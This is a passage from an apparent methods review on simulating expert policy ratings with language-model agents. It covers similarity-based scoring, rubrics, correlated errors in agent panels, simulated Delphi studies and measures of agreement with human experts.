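Suppose an agent writes that compulsory insurance would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, although premiums would be hard to set at first. Its similarities to the five reference statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", are 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.60 (invented figures). Dividing by 0.01 turns the gap of 0.01 between the top two into a gap of 1, so "agree" becomes e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as "strongly agree". The probabilities come out at about 0.01%, 0.2%, 3.5%, 70.4% and 25.9%, and the expected vote is

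v ≈ 1(0.0001) + 2(0.002) + 3(0.035) + 4(0.704) + 5(0.259) ≈ 4.22.

The similarities in this example are close together because real ones are. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, notes that the similarities between one answer and all five reference statements typically span only 0.05 to 0.10, even though the statements express opposite opinions. This happens because texts on the same subject have similar embeddings. Researchers therefore have to magnify small differences, and the score depends on the rule they use. The table applies four such rules to the invented similarities.

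| Rule | Probability of "strongly agree" | Expected vote |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with T = 0.01 (Gürdal and Torul) | 26% | 4.22 |
| Softmax with T = 0.1 | 25% | 3.40 |
| Subtract the lowest similarity, then divide by the total (Maier and colleagues) | 31% | 3.85 |
| Stretch the similarities to run from 0 to 1, then softmax with T = 0.15 (Vera Pichardo) | 30% | 4.21 |

Gürdal and Torul report that moderate changes to T did not alter their main findings. But scores from two studies that used different rules would not be comparable, and a gap of 0.8 points is larger than many differences between policies.

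Maier and colleagues tested semantic similarity rating on 57 consumer product surveys with 9,300 human answers. On a scale where 1 means the simulated and human distributions match perfectly, GPT-4o scored 0.26 when it gave numbers directly, 0.72 when a second call to the same model rated its written answer, and 0.88 with semantic similarity rating. The correlation between real and simulated product averages rose from about 80% to 90% of the attainable maximum.

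There are two reasons to discount this. The researchers tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, and the distributions were easy to match because people liked nearly all the products about equally. When the researchers removed all demographic information from the prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the match between the distributions rose to 0.91, but the ranking of products became much worse.

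The method did worse than a plain vote on the economists' propositions. The best model's rounded expected vote matched the economists' most common answer on about 38% of propositions, compared with about 65% for the best plain vote. Rounding puts the expected vote at a disadvantage here, but its correlation with the economists' mean answer, which needs no rounding, was also lower than the plain vote's for all 15 models.

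Gürdal and Torul interpret the results differently. The similarity method gave "strongly agree" 22.3% of the probability and "strongly disagree" 13.9%, which they take as a sign that the models' reasoning expresses stronger opinions than their votes. But the five shares are 22.3%, 24.2%, 18.7%, 20.9% and 13.9%, and a method that could barely tell the five statements apart would also give each roughly a fifth. Matching the economists' distribution (without abstentions) would require moving 23% of the similarity method's answers to another point on the scale, compared with 30% for the plain votes and 26% for equal fifths. The similarity method is therefore closer to the economists' overall distribution than the plain votes are, but only slightly closer than a distribution that ignores the questions.

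One of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also wrote the reference statements. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that this may favour Claude models on the similarity measures. Of the 15 models, Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest average gap between its vote and its similarity score. This would be expected if its explanations resembled its own reference statements, but it doesn't prove that they did. Human experts could write the statements instead, or researchers could use written reasons collected in a survey.

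In Vera Pichardo's tests on 69 human-written answers that a person had also rated, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same rating in 87% of cases and GPT-4o in 83%. Semantic similarity rating matched the human rating in 65% to 77%, depending on the settings and the embedding model. The wording of the reference statements mattered most. In a pilot with 17 answers, replacing formal survey phrases with everyday language raised exact matches from 53% to 82%. On questions about importance, which resemble those in policy surveys, two embedding models got only three of nine cases right.

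The argument for using embeddings is that they give an independent rating, whereas a model that rates its own text may repeat its own habits. Vera Pichardo tested this on 345 texts that Claude had written to express a given rating. The variance of Claude's errors was 0.21, against 0.87 for the embedding similarity method. Pichardo calls this compression, but smaller errors are usually a good thing. More worryingly, Claude rated the texts 0.23 points too low on average, while the similarity method was nearly unbiased. Averaging over many agents removes random error but leaves bias, so either method could be better for a large panel. GPT-4o made errors of almost the same size on Claude's texts, so using another company's model as the rater is not much of a safeguard.

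### Scoring a proposal against a rubric

A rubric splits the judgement into criteria, gives each criterion a weight and adds up the weighted scores. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for AI policy documents, with 31 criteria across five goals: safety and security, national security, antitrust, civil and human rights, and industrial policy. The rubric draws on interviews with 24 experts and an analysis of 91 policies.

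For the safety goal, testing requirements have a weight of 25%. Incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight have 15% each. Whistleblower protection, outside audits and physical safety have 10% each. The prompt asks a model to score every criterion from 0 ("not addressed") through 50 (moderate, explicit coverage) to 100 (a central focus with enforceable mandates), and to justify each score. A bill that scores 100 on testing, 50 on incident reporting, 25 on whistleblowers and 0 on everything else gets

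0.25 × 100 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.10 × 25 = 35.

A strict testing law gets a low safety score because the rubric rewards breadth. One expert made the related objection that rubrics with many lines might encourage too much intervention.

These scores measure how much attention a document gives to a goal. Carvão and colleagues state that the scores do not measure whether the policy is effective or desirable, so a high safety score does not mean that an expert would support the bill.

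The researchers compared six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with what they call a rubric-calibrated model. This embedding pipeline cuts each document into 200-word passages, measures the similarity of each passage to each criterion and keeps the highest value. It uses no expert scores, so it is not survey-calibrated. The table shows the results for the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms.

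| Goal | Rubric-calibrated model | Range of the six commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | 50.3 | 77.5 to 100 |
| Civil and human rights | 46.0 | 29.0 to 60.3 |
| Safety and security | 44.4 | 0 to 28.3 |
| National security | 42.8 | 0 to 11.3 |
| Industrial policy | 39.2 | 0 to 4.2 |

Carvão and colleagues compared the models on five documents in this way. The commercial models' scores differed from the rubric-calibrated ones by 32 points on average. The gap was about 15 points for a document's main goal and 36 for the other four goals. The researchers conclude that commercial models identify a document's main topic but miss its secondary provisions.

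The commercial models' scores may well be closer to the truth. The pipeline gives the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law of 1890, 41.2 for antitrust and 40.7 for national security, which suggests that it rarely gives a low score to anything written in legal language. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings compress the range of scores and that the pipeline does not distinguish between promoting, restricting and exempting something, so a law that banned outside audits could score as highly on audits as one that required them. The commercial models were also limited, since the prompt included at most 35,000 characters of each document. Without human scores for the same documents, the 32-point gap between the two methods does not show which of them is wrong.

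A rubric makes a simulated rating easier to check, since a reader can see which criterion produced the score and dispute its weight, but the weights are hard to set. The experts Carvão and colleagues interviewed found them too abstract to criticise as numbers, so the researchers set them using the experts' general comments and the policy texts. Researchers with a survey of expert ratings could instead score each option on the criteria and estimate the weights that best reproduce the experts' overall ratings. That would need many more rated options than criteria, and none of the surveys in the first section would be large enough to do it reliably with 31 criteria.

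## Combining many agents into a panel

Researchers rarely use just one agent. Once they have a prompt that produces a rating, they can run it with a thousand personas and average the results, and a panel of that size looks more convincing than a survey of 51 people. Human panels usually become more accurate as they grow, because some experts rate an option too high, others rate it too low, and the errors partly cancel. But agents built on the same model make many of the same errors, and averaging doesn't remove those.

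Suppose a model was trained on mostly favourable writing about insurers and rates compulsory insurance half a point higher than real economists would, whatever persona it is given. A thousand digital twins built on this model, with different careers and earlier answers, will give a range of ratings, but their average will still be half a point too high.

### The effective number of raters

Let e_i be agent i's error on an option, meaning its rating minus the correct one (for example, the average that a very large expert panel would give). Across many options, each agent's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. If r is 0, the agents' errors are unrelated. If r is 1, they always err together. The sum of n errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², so the average error ē has variance

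Var(ē) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average error of m independent raters has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 1,000 agents with r = 0.6, this is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.6) = 1,000 / 600.4, or about 1.7.

| Correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit (1/r) |
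|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the correlation between agents' errors is r = 0.6, the first ten agents are equivalent to 1.56 independent raters, and the next 990 add about a tenth of a rater. If one agent is typically wrong by a point, the average of 1,000 such agents would typically be wrong by 0.77 points, compared with 0.03 if their errors were independent. A margin of error that treats the agents as 1,000 separate people would therefore be far too narrow. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes limiting the number of simulated answers counted, based on how far simulated and real answers differ.

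The formula counts raters who are each as accurate as one agent, so 1.7 raters does not mean 1.7 economists. A good model may start out closer to the profession's average than a typical economist is. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* expresses a model's accuracy as a number of people, and the best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were worth 21 and 23 randomly chosen respondents on older surveys. The formula also leaves out any error that is the same for every option. If all the agents rate everything 0.3 points too high, r and the ranking stay the same, but every score is wrong.

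*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured r using 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate and have known answers. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 agents are equivalent to 1.10 independent agents. Averaging 30 answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

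The agents were independent draws from a distribution centred on the wrong number, and did not influence one another. When the researchers subtracted the model's average error on a question, the remaining errors were uncorrelated between agents. The agents all had the same prompt, whereas survey-calibrated agents have different ones, which should lower r somewhat.

### Mixing models from different developers

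One remedy is to build the panel from several models. In the same experiment, errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 agents with that correlation would be equivalent to 1.65 independent raters. If a very large panel is split equally among M models, the average correlation between two agents' errors is 0.906/M + 0.591(1 − 1/M). Such a panel is equivalent to 1.10 independent raters with one model, 1.34 with two, 1.53 with five and never more than 1.69, however many models it has. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams of the same models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than the best single-model team.

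Their models were small, and larger ones are not obviously more diverse. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge how one sentence relates to another. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the most common label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more models like them could not raise that above about 2.6. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer (about 0.44) than between models from different developers (0.39). The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

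Ten human labellers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. This comparison favours the humans, because any mistake most of them made was counted as the correct answer. Using experts' average rating as the benchmark creates the same bias, since it hides any error the experts share.

Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to rating policies, and the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers, so mixing models may become less useful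 as they improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Some of the higher correlations are inflated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If an event has a 50% chance and then happens, two forecasters who both correctly said 50% each have an error of −0.5, so their errors look related even if they never shared a source. The résumé figure has a milder version of this problem. Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from every model's rating, so any quirk in that rating looks like an error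 the models share.

The cleaner measurements put r at about 0.4 to 0.6 between different models, so a mixed panel is equivalent to at most 1.7 to 2.5 independent raters. Using models from several developers is still worthwhile because it costs little and reduces the effect of any one model's peculiarities, but a weak model can make the average worse. None of these correlations comes from expert ratings of policies, but researchers who have held-out options can calculate r for their own panel.

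### A simulated Delphi study

In a human Delphi study, experts see the group's reasons as well as its numbers, so one person with a good argument can change the result. Averaging separate answers leaves out this exchange of arguments, which is a reason to simulate the whole procedure. Lorenz and Fritz simulated it in *Scalable Delphi*, first released in February 2026, mostly to estimate risks from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Their procedure has six steps.

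1. The researchers define one quantity and write a briefing with the evidence and assumptions.
2. They write five personas. For the cyberattack questions these were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
3. Each agent gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons without seeing the others' answers.
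4. Another call to a language model plays the mediator. It summarises the spread of the estimates, the arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement, without naming anyone or recommending a value.
5. Each agent reads the summary and keeps or revises its estimate.
6. Software takes the mean or median of the final estimates.

One of the quantities was the size of a ransom payment. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. It was unclear whether the question meant the average among those who pay or the average over all victims, which is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. The human experts in the original study gave the average among those who pay. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the model, four of the five agents started from the average over all victims and estimated $170,000 to $180,000 for the least capable AI system, while the fifth estimated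 $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. The fifth agent had read the question as intended, but it then cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier.

The same thing nearly happened with GPT-5.1, but there the dissenting agent kept its estimate and pointed out that the others had probably mixed in the chance of payment. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten agents started within 6% of $550,000. The written record made the mistake easy to find and fix, an advantage over a human panel that has disbanded. But the discussion had eliminated the right answer in one of the two panels. A mediator that reports the mean and points out the outlier gives agents a reason to conform that is unrelated to the argument. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), each forecasting agent instead sees two others'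 full reasons in the second round, along with a note that it need not change its forecast.

### Testing estimates that nobody can check

Nobody can observe the true probability that a hypothetical attacker succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass. They started with similar quantities whose values are known, the success rates of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked five agents to estimate it from the rest. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the mean of the remaining results gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. The agents were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

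This test used a single round without a mediator, so it supports the models' first estimates but provides little evidence about the discussion. The task was also easier than rating a policy, because the agents could see how similar systems had scored.

The second test was whether the estimates responded to evidence. When the researchers removed the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlation within each type of task fell from 0.71 to 0.30 on one benchmark, from 0.97 to −0.22 on another and from 0.92 to −0.40 on the third.

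They then compared the agents with human experts in three earlier studies. In one, experts estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's differed from it by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's panel must differ from the second by at least 11.6, which makes its closeness to the first less impressive.

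The simulated panels agreed least with human experts on open-ended quantities. When asked how many groups would carry out ransomware attacks with the most capable AI system, human experts gave a median of 30, GPT-5.1's agents 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's agents 175. In a study of sea-level rise, both simulated panels estimated that ice sheets would contribute about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120.

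The personas contributed little. In the ransomware study, agents with different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while agents with the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion, the gap between personas had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the estimates by only 2 to 3 points. Using five personas on one model is therefore close to asking one rater five times. Such a panel is cheap, though. GPT-5.1's panel completed the ransomware study in 11 minutes for about $11.

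### Experts cloned by name and statements rewritten by AI

In *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*, Mueller, Thoring and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate each member of a real Delphi panel. Twenty experts had rated 23 scenarios about the future of offices, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). In 2023 the researchers gave GPT-4 each expert's name, position and years of experience and asked it to rate the scenarios as that person would, drawing on whatever they had published. The correlation between the experts' ratings and the simulated ones was 0.11, so the simulations were close to useless as copies of individuals.

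A simpler prompt that gave only a field of expertise did much better for the panel as a whole. The average ratings of the simulated and real panels had a correlation of 0.64 across the scenarios. But the simulated ratings varied much less within each scenario, with an average standard deviation of 0.47 compared with 1.13 for the humans, so the 20 simulated experts were mostly repeating one moderately informed opinion. This is weak evidence about survey-calibrated twins, because GPT-4 is now old and the twins had none of the experts' earlier answers to work with.

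Nello (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, kept the human panel and used AI to revise statements between rounds. Fifty specialists and patient representatives, split into two groups of 25, voted on 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% agreed. Human reviewers rewrote the failed statements for one group. For the other, AI agents read the comments, retrieved evidence and drafted revisions, which two people checked.

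| | Passed in round 1 | Passed in round 2 | Failed statements that later passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human revision | 20 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 6 of 8 |
| AI-assisted revision | 13 of 28 | 24 of 28 | 11 of 15 |

The AI group's pass rate rose by 39 percentage points and the human group's by 21, but the AI group started lower. Both groups had voted on the same statements in the first round, so the AI group's panelists were more critical. The last column is a fairer comparison, and its figures of 75% and 73% are practically the same. More agreement is also not always better, since a reviewer can win votes by making a statement vaguer. Still, the study shows a more modest use of AI in a Delphi study, which leaves the judgement to experts and is easier to defend than a simulated panel.

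### What discussion does to disagreement

Discussion can make agents agree without making them more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of agents debate their estimates for three rounds. The spread within teams fell by 93%, while the error that all the agents shared hardly changed. Agents improved at least as much when they reconsidered their answers without seeing anyone else's. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, a measure of disagreement fell from 0.49 to 0.19 among Claude Opus 4.1's agents and from 0.73 to 0.55 among the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from differences between models, because the final spread is too narrow.

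Zhu, Hu and colleagues reran three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o agents in place of the human participants (*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, November 2026). The experiments tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, whether deaths make an incident look deliberate, and whether people judge a proposal differently depending on who wrote it. The agents talked in a chatroom, either as equals or as advisers to a leader, and then answered privately. The experimental change moved human and simulated groups in the same direction in five of the six comparisons. They matched in four on a stricter test that also considered statistical significance.

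The table gives the variance of members' final answers within a group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Experiment | Type of group | Human | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses and risk | Equals | 0.130 | 0.203 |
| Losses and risk | With a leader | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Deaths and intent | Equals | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Deaths and intent | With a leader | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Author of a proposal | Equals | 0.042 | 0.013 |
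| Author of a proposal | With a leader | 0.042 | 0.012 |

The simulated groups disagreed more than the human groups in the first experiment and less in the other two. This comparison covers only 879 of 1,619 matched cases, because at least one agent gave no usable answer in the rest. In groups of equals, humans who thought everyone agreed reported the group's decision, which hides some private disagreement.

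The transcripts Zhu and colleagues examined suggest why the pattern varies. Agents rarely changed their minds. In the first experiment, the personas included attitudes to risk, which the agents defended to the end. In the second, agents were cautious from the start because they focused on a phrase in the scenario about the lack of further information. The personas and the wording therefore seem to have determined most of the disagreement before the discussion began, though the researchers measured it only at the end. The instructions probably also explain why these agents held their positions while the Delphi agents converged. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to stay in character, whereas a Delphi agent sees the group's average and has to reconsider.

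Agents may also respond to the mere mention of an idea. Le and colleagues tested this in PolicyCast, the simulation they built around their dataset of AI policies. An agent playing an organisation adopted a particular action in 5.8% of cases when nobody proposed it and in 35.5% after another agent argued for it. When the prompt listed the action as an available option, the figure was 40.5%, so arguing for the action had no more effect than listing it. If ratings work in the same way, a mediator's summary could shift a panel's ratings just by mentioning an idea.

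### One prompt or many agents

PolicyCast also tested whether separate agents are necessary. Le and colleagues asked three models which of 34 types of stakeholder, such as chipmakers and AI labs, a policy would affect, and whether each would gain or lose. They compared a single prompt covering all the stakeholders with a separate agent for each one. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, weighting gains and losses equally. Across 153 policies, the single prompt scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher on all three models. Letting the separate agents read each other's answers and revise once changed the score by at most 0.02.

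Longer discussions did not help either. In a test of one model on 20 policies, 20 rounds of debate changed only 4% of the answers, and 20 rounds of private messages lowered the score by 0.09. The single prompt may have done better because gains and losses are relative, and a model that considers the chipmaker and its customers together can compare them. The evidence is limited because the three models are old (one is GPT-3.5), another language model extracted the reference answers from published expert analyses, and predicting who gains from a policy is different from rating it.

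Even so, the result is consistent with the one for survey respondents. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* found that a panel of sixteen personas did not consistently beat asking the model once for the share of people giving each answer. Researchers who want a panel's average or spread should probably start with a single request and add agents only if they improve results on held-out options. Separate agents make more sense when each is based on a real expert's answers and researchers want to know what that expert would say.

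## How agreement with human experts is measured

To find out whether adding agents improves a simulated panel, researchers have to compare its ratings with the human benchmark, the ratings that real experts gave the same options. They use several measures, and a rater can look excellent on one and useless on another.

### The common measures

Exact match is the share of options on which the simulated rater gives the same answer as the experts. Near match also counts answers that are one point away on the scale. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two ratings, in scale points. Correlation (Pearson's r, from −1 to 1) measures how closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together across options. Rank agreement, usually Spearman's correlation, measures how similarly the two sets of ratings order the options.

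Suppose a panel rates ten options from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the most common answers, one per option, are 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The table shows how three invented raters score against these answers.

| Simulated rater | Exact match | Near match | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "agree" | 40% | 80% | 0.8 | undefined | undefined |
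| Rates every option one point too low | 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copies the panel on eight options, gives a 5 to the two it rejects | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A rater that always answers "agree" gets a near match of 80%, because it misses by more than a point only when the panel disagrees with a statement, and expert panels rarely do. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, it would have missed by more than a point on only 4.5% of the ratings. It would also be within a point of 82% of the answers from the Clark Center's economists, leaving out abstentions. The 96.6% near match that Gürdal and Torul report for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less impressive given these baselines, although they scored the model against the most common answer to each proposition, not against individual votes. Its exact match was 58.9%.

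The rater that is always one point too low ranks the options perfectly but would mislead anyone who adopts every option above 3.5, and correlation doesn't reflect this error. The rater that copies eight answers has the best exact match and the smallest error of the three, yet its top-rated options include both of those the panel opposes. For choosing between policies, rank agreement is probably the most useful single number, but it counts a swap between two nearly tied options the same as any other swap. Both kinds of correlation also rise when a few absurd options that everyone rejects are added to the list, even though the rater is no better at the hard choices.

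Some statistics subtract the agreement that a rater would get by luck. The best known is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed exact match and p_e is the match expected if each rater kept its usual mix of answers but assigned them at random. For the rater that always says "agree", both are 0.4, so κ is 0. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic at all. Plain kappa treats a near miss like a complete miss, so for ordered scales Caban recommends a weighted version or Krippendorff's alpha, which can also cope with missing ratings. That matters for expert surveys, where respondents often choose "I don't know".

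To test whether a simulator reproduces the spread of expert opinion, researchers compare whole distributions of answers. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions identical. Jensen–Shannon divergence also runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), but it compares each distribution with the average of the two. Neither measure accounts for the order of the scale. If every expert says "agree" on a five-point scale, a simulator that always says "strongly agree" and one that always says "strongly disagree" both get the worst possible score. Earth mover's distance is the smallest average number of steps answers must move to make the distributions match, so it gives the first simulator 1 and the second 3.

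### The noise ceiling

A panel's average rating contains noise, because a different 20 experts would have given somewhat different ratings. No rater can therefore be expected to match the average perfectly, and the highest agreement a rater could be expected to reach is called the noise ceiling.

Write an expert's rating of an option as T + E, where T is the average that an unlimited number of similar experts would give and E is that expert's own departure from it. The reliability of a single expert is the share of the variance across options that comes from T,

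r = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(E)].

This is also the correlation one would expect between two experts' ratings (and not, as with the panels of agents, between their errors). Averaging n experts divides Var(E) by n, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the panel's average:

R = n·r / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With r = 0.3 and 20 experts, R = 6 / 6.7, or about 0.90. A perfect simulated rater would always report T. The covariance of its ratings with the panel's average is Var(T), and dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of √R, about 0.95. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models with human judgements, uses both formulas. The table gives the ceiling on this correlation for panels of several sizes, including the six security staff whom Giarimpampa and colleagues recruited and the 51 respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues.

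| Reliability of one expert | 1 expert | 6 experts | 20 experts | 51 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A ceiling of 0.95 is far above what a typical human expert achieves. With r = 0.3, one expert's ratings have an expected correlation of only about 0.52 with the average of the other 19. A simulated rater that reaches 0.6 therefore beats the typical expert but is still far below the ceiling, and a paper can report either comparison. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both benchmarks, but for the ideal rater it uses R instead of its square root. In this example, that would lower the ceiling to 0.90, and a rater with a correlation of 0.85 would seem to reach 95% of the maximum instead of 90%.

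Randomness in the model's answers lowers the highest achievable score further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) approximates this limit as the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. If two runs of the same agent correlate at 0.8, the limit falls from 0.95 to about 0.85, so it helps to average several runs before making comparisons.

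Researchers usually estimate reliability by splitting the panel into random halves, correlating the halves' average ratings and using the Spearman–Brown formula to project the result to the full panel. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) used this method on surveys of social norms and found an average ceiling of 0.90, so noise made up about a fifth of the variance between societies.

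Comparing two random halves of the human respondents also helps to interpret a low score. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to predict how residents of the Baltimore area would answer 22 survey questions. The two halves ranked the questions by average answer almost identically (0.98), so the model's lower rank correlation of 0.71 reflects its own errors. In a ranking by how far conservatives and liberals differed, the halves agreed only at 0.35 and the model scored 0.08. The model's score is still poor, but much of what it failed to predict was noise.

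### Accuracy relative to people's own consistency

Digital twins need a different ceiling, because the benchmark is one person's answer and people change their answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built agents of 1,052 participants. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours, and each agent's prompt contained the whole transcript. The agents matched 68.85% of the participants' first answers to the General Social Survey. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own first answers. Dividing 68.85% by 81.25% gives the well-known normalised accuracy of 0.85.

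This is a sensible correction, but it makes weak predictors look strong. A November 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 and 150 questions, also includes the score for always giving the most common answer to each question. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency each method closes.

| Prediction from | Correct answers | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
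|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Agent with demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

An agent that knows only a person's demographics scores 0.76, barely better than using no agent. The interviews clearly help, and closing half to two-thirds of the gap is a real achievement, but a less dramatic one than scores of 0.87 or 0.92 suggest.

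The denominator is also flawed because a retest understates how reliable people's answers were. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out that some of the change in their answers reflects real changes of opinion. Dividing by too low a figure inflates the agents' scores. Researchers would also have to persuade busy experts to fill in the same survey twice.

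### Naive baselines

A naive baseline is a crude prediction, such as always giving the most common answer, that a simulated rater should beat before anyone takes it seriously. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, July 2026) presents a benchmark centred on such baselines. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the demographics of real respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey (63 countries in the sample) and had to predict each person's answers.

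Chen and colleagues' main baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among demographically similar people. They built it from half of the respondents and tested it on the others. On the American questions, the table and the best language model were each right 58.9% of the time, while a logistic regression on the same demographics was right 62.2% of the time. On the values questions, the table scored about 39% and no model exceeded 28%. The models did not do better with partial credit for near misses, or with log-loss and the Brier score, which grade the probability that a model assigns to the person's actual answer.

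The same models predicted overall shares of opinion well. When they stated distributions for the American questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers was only 0.011 to 0.023. Judged by this measure alone, the simulation would appear to work.

Like the ridge regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted, the lookup table used other people's answers to the same question, which don't exist for a new policy. A fair baseline for an unrated option can use only ratings of other options, such as the panel's average across all earlier options or the rating of the most similar one. Bafna and colleagues built two statistical baselines from the previous year's answers alone. These scored 0.22 and 0.19 at ranking the new questions, against the model's 0.71. This is better evidence for simulation than most results that only beat random guessing, because the baselines, like the model, had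 no answers to the new questions.

### A ladder of tests

How much a good score means depends on what the researchers withheld from the agents. The four usual tests can be ordered from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What the agents have not seen | How a rater could pass without judging policies |
|---|---|---|
| New runs | Nothing new | Repeat itself |
| New experts | Some experts' ratings | Repeat the other experts' average for each option |
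| Held-out options | All ratings of some options | Copy the rating of a very similar option |
| New policy fields | All ratings in a whole field | Rely on a general tendency, such as favouring everything |

Repeated runs test only whether a rater is consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a test–retest reliability of 0.93 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.78 for people in published studies. Small changes to the prompt can reduce that consistency. Chen and colleagues found that rerunning the same prompt changed 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, while reversing the order of the options changed 9.8%.

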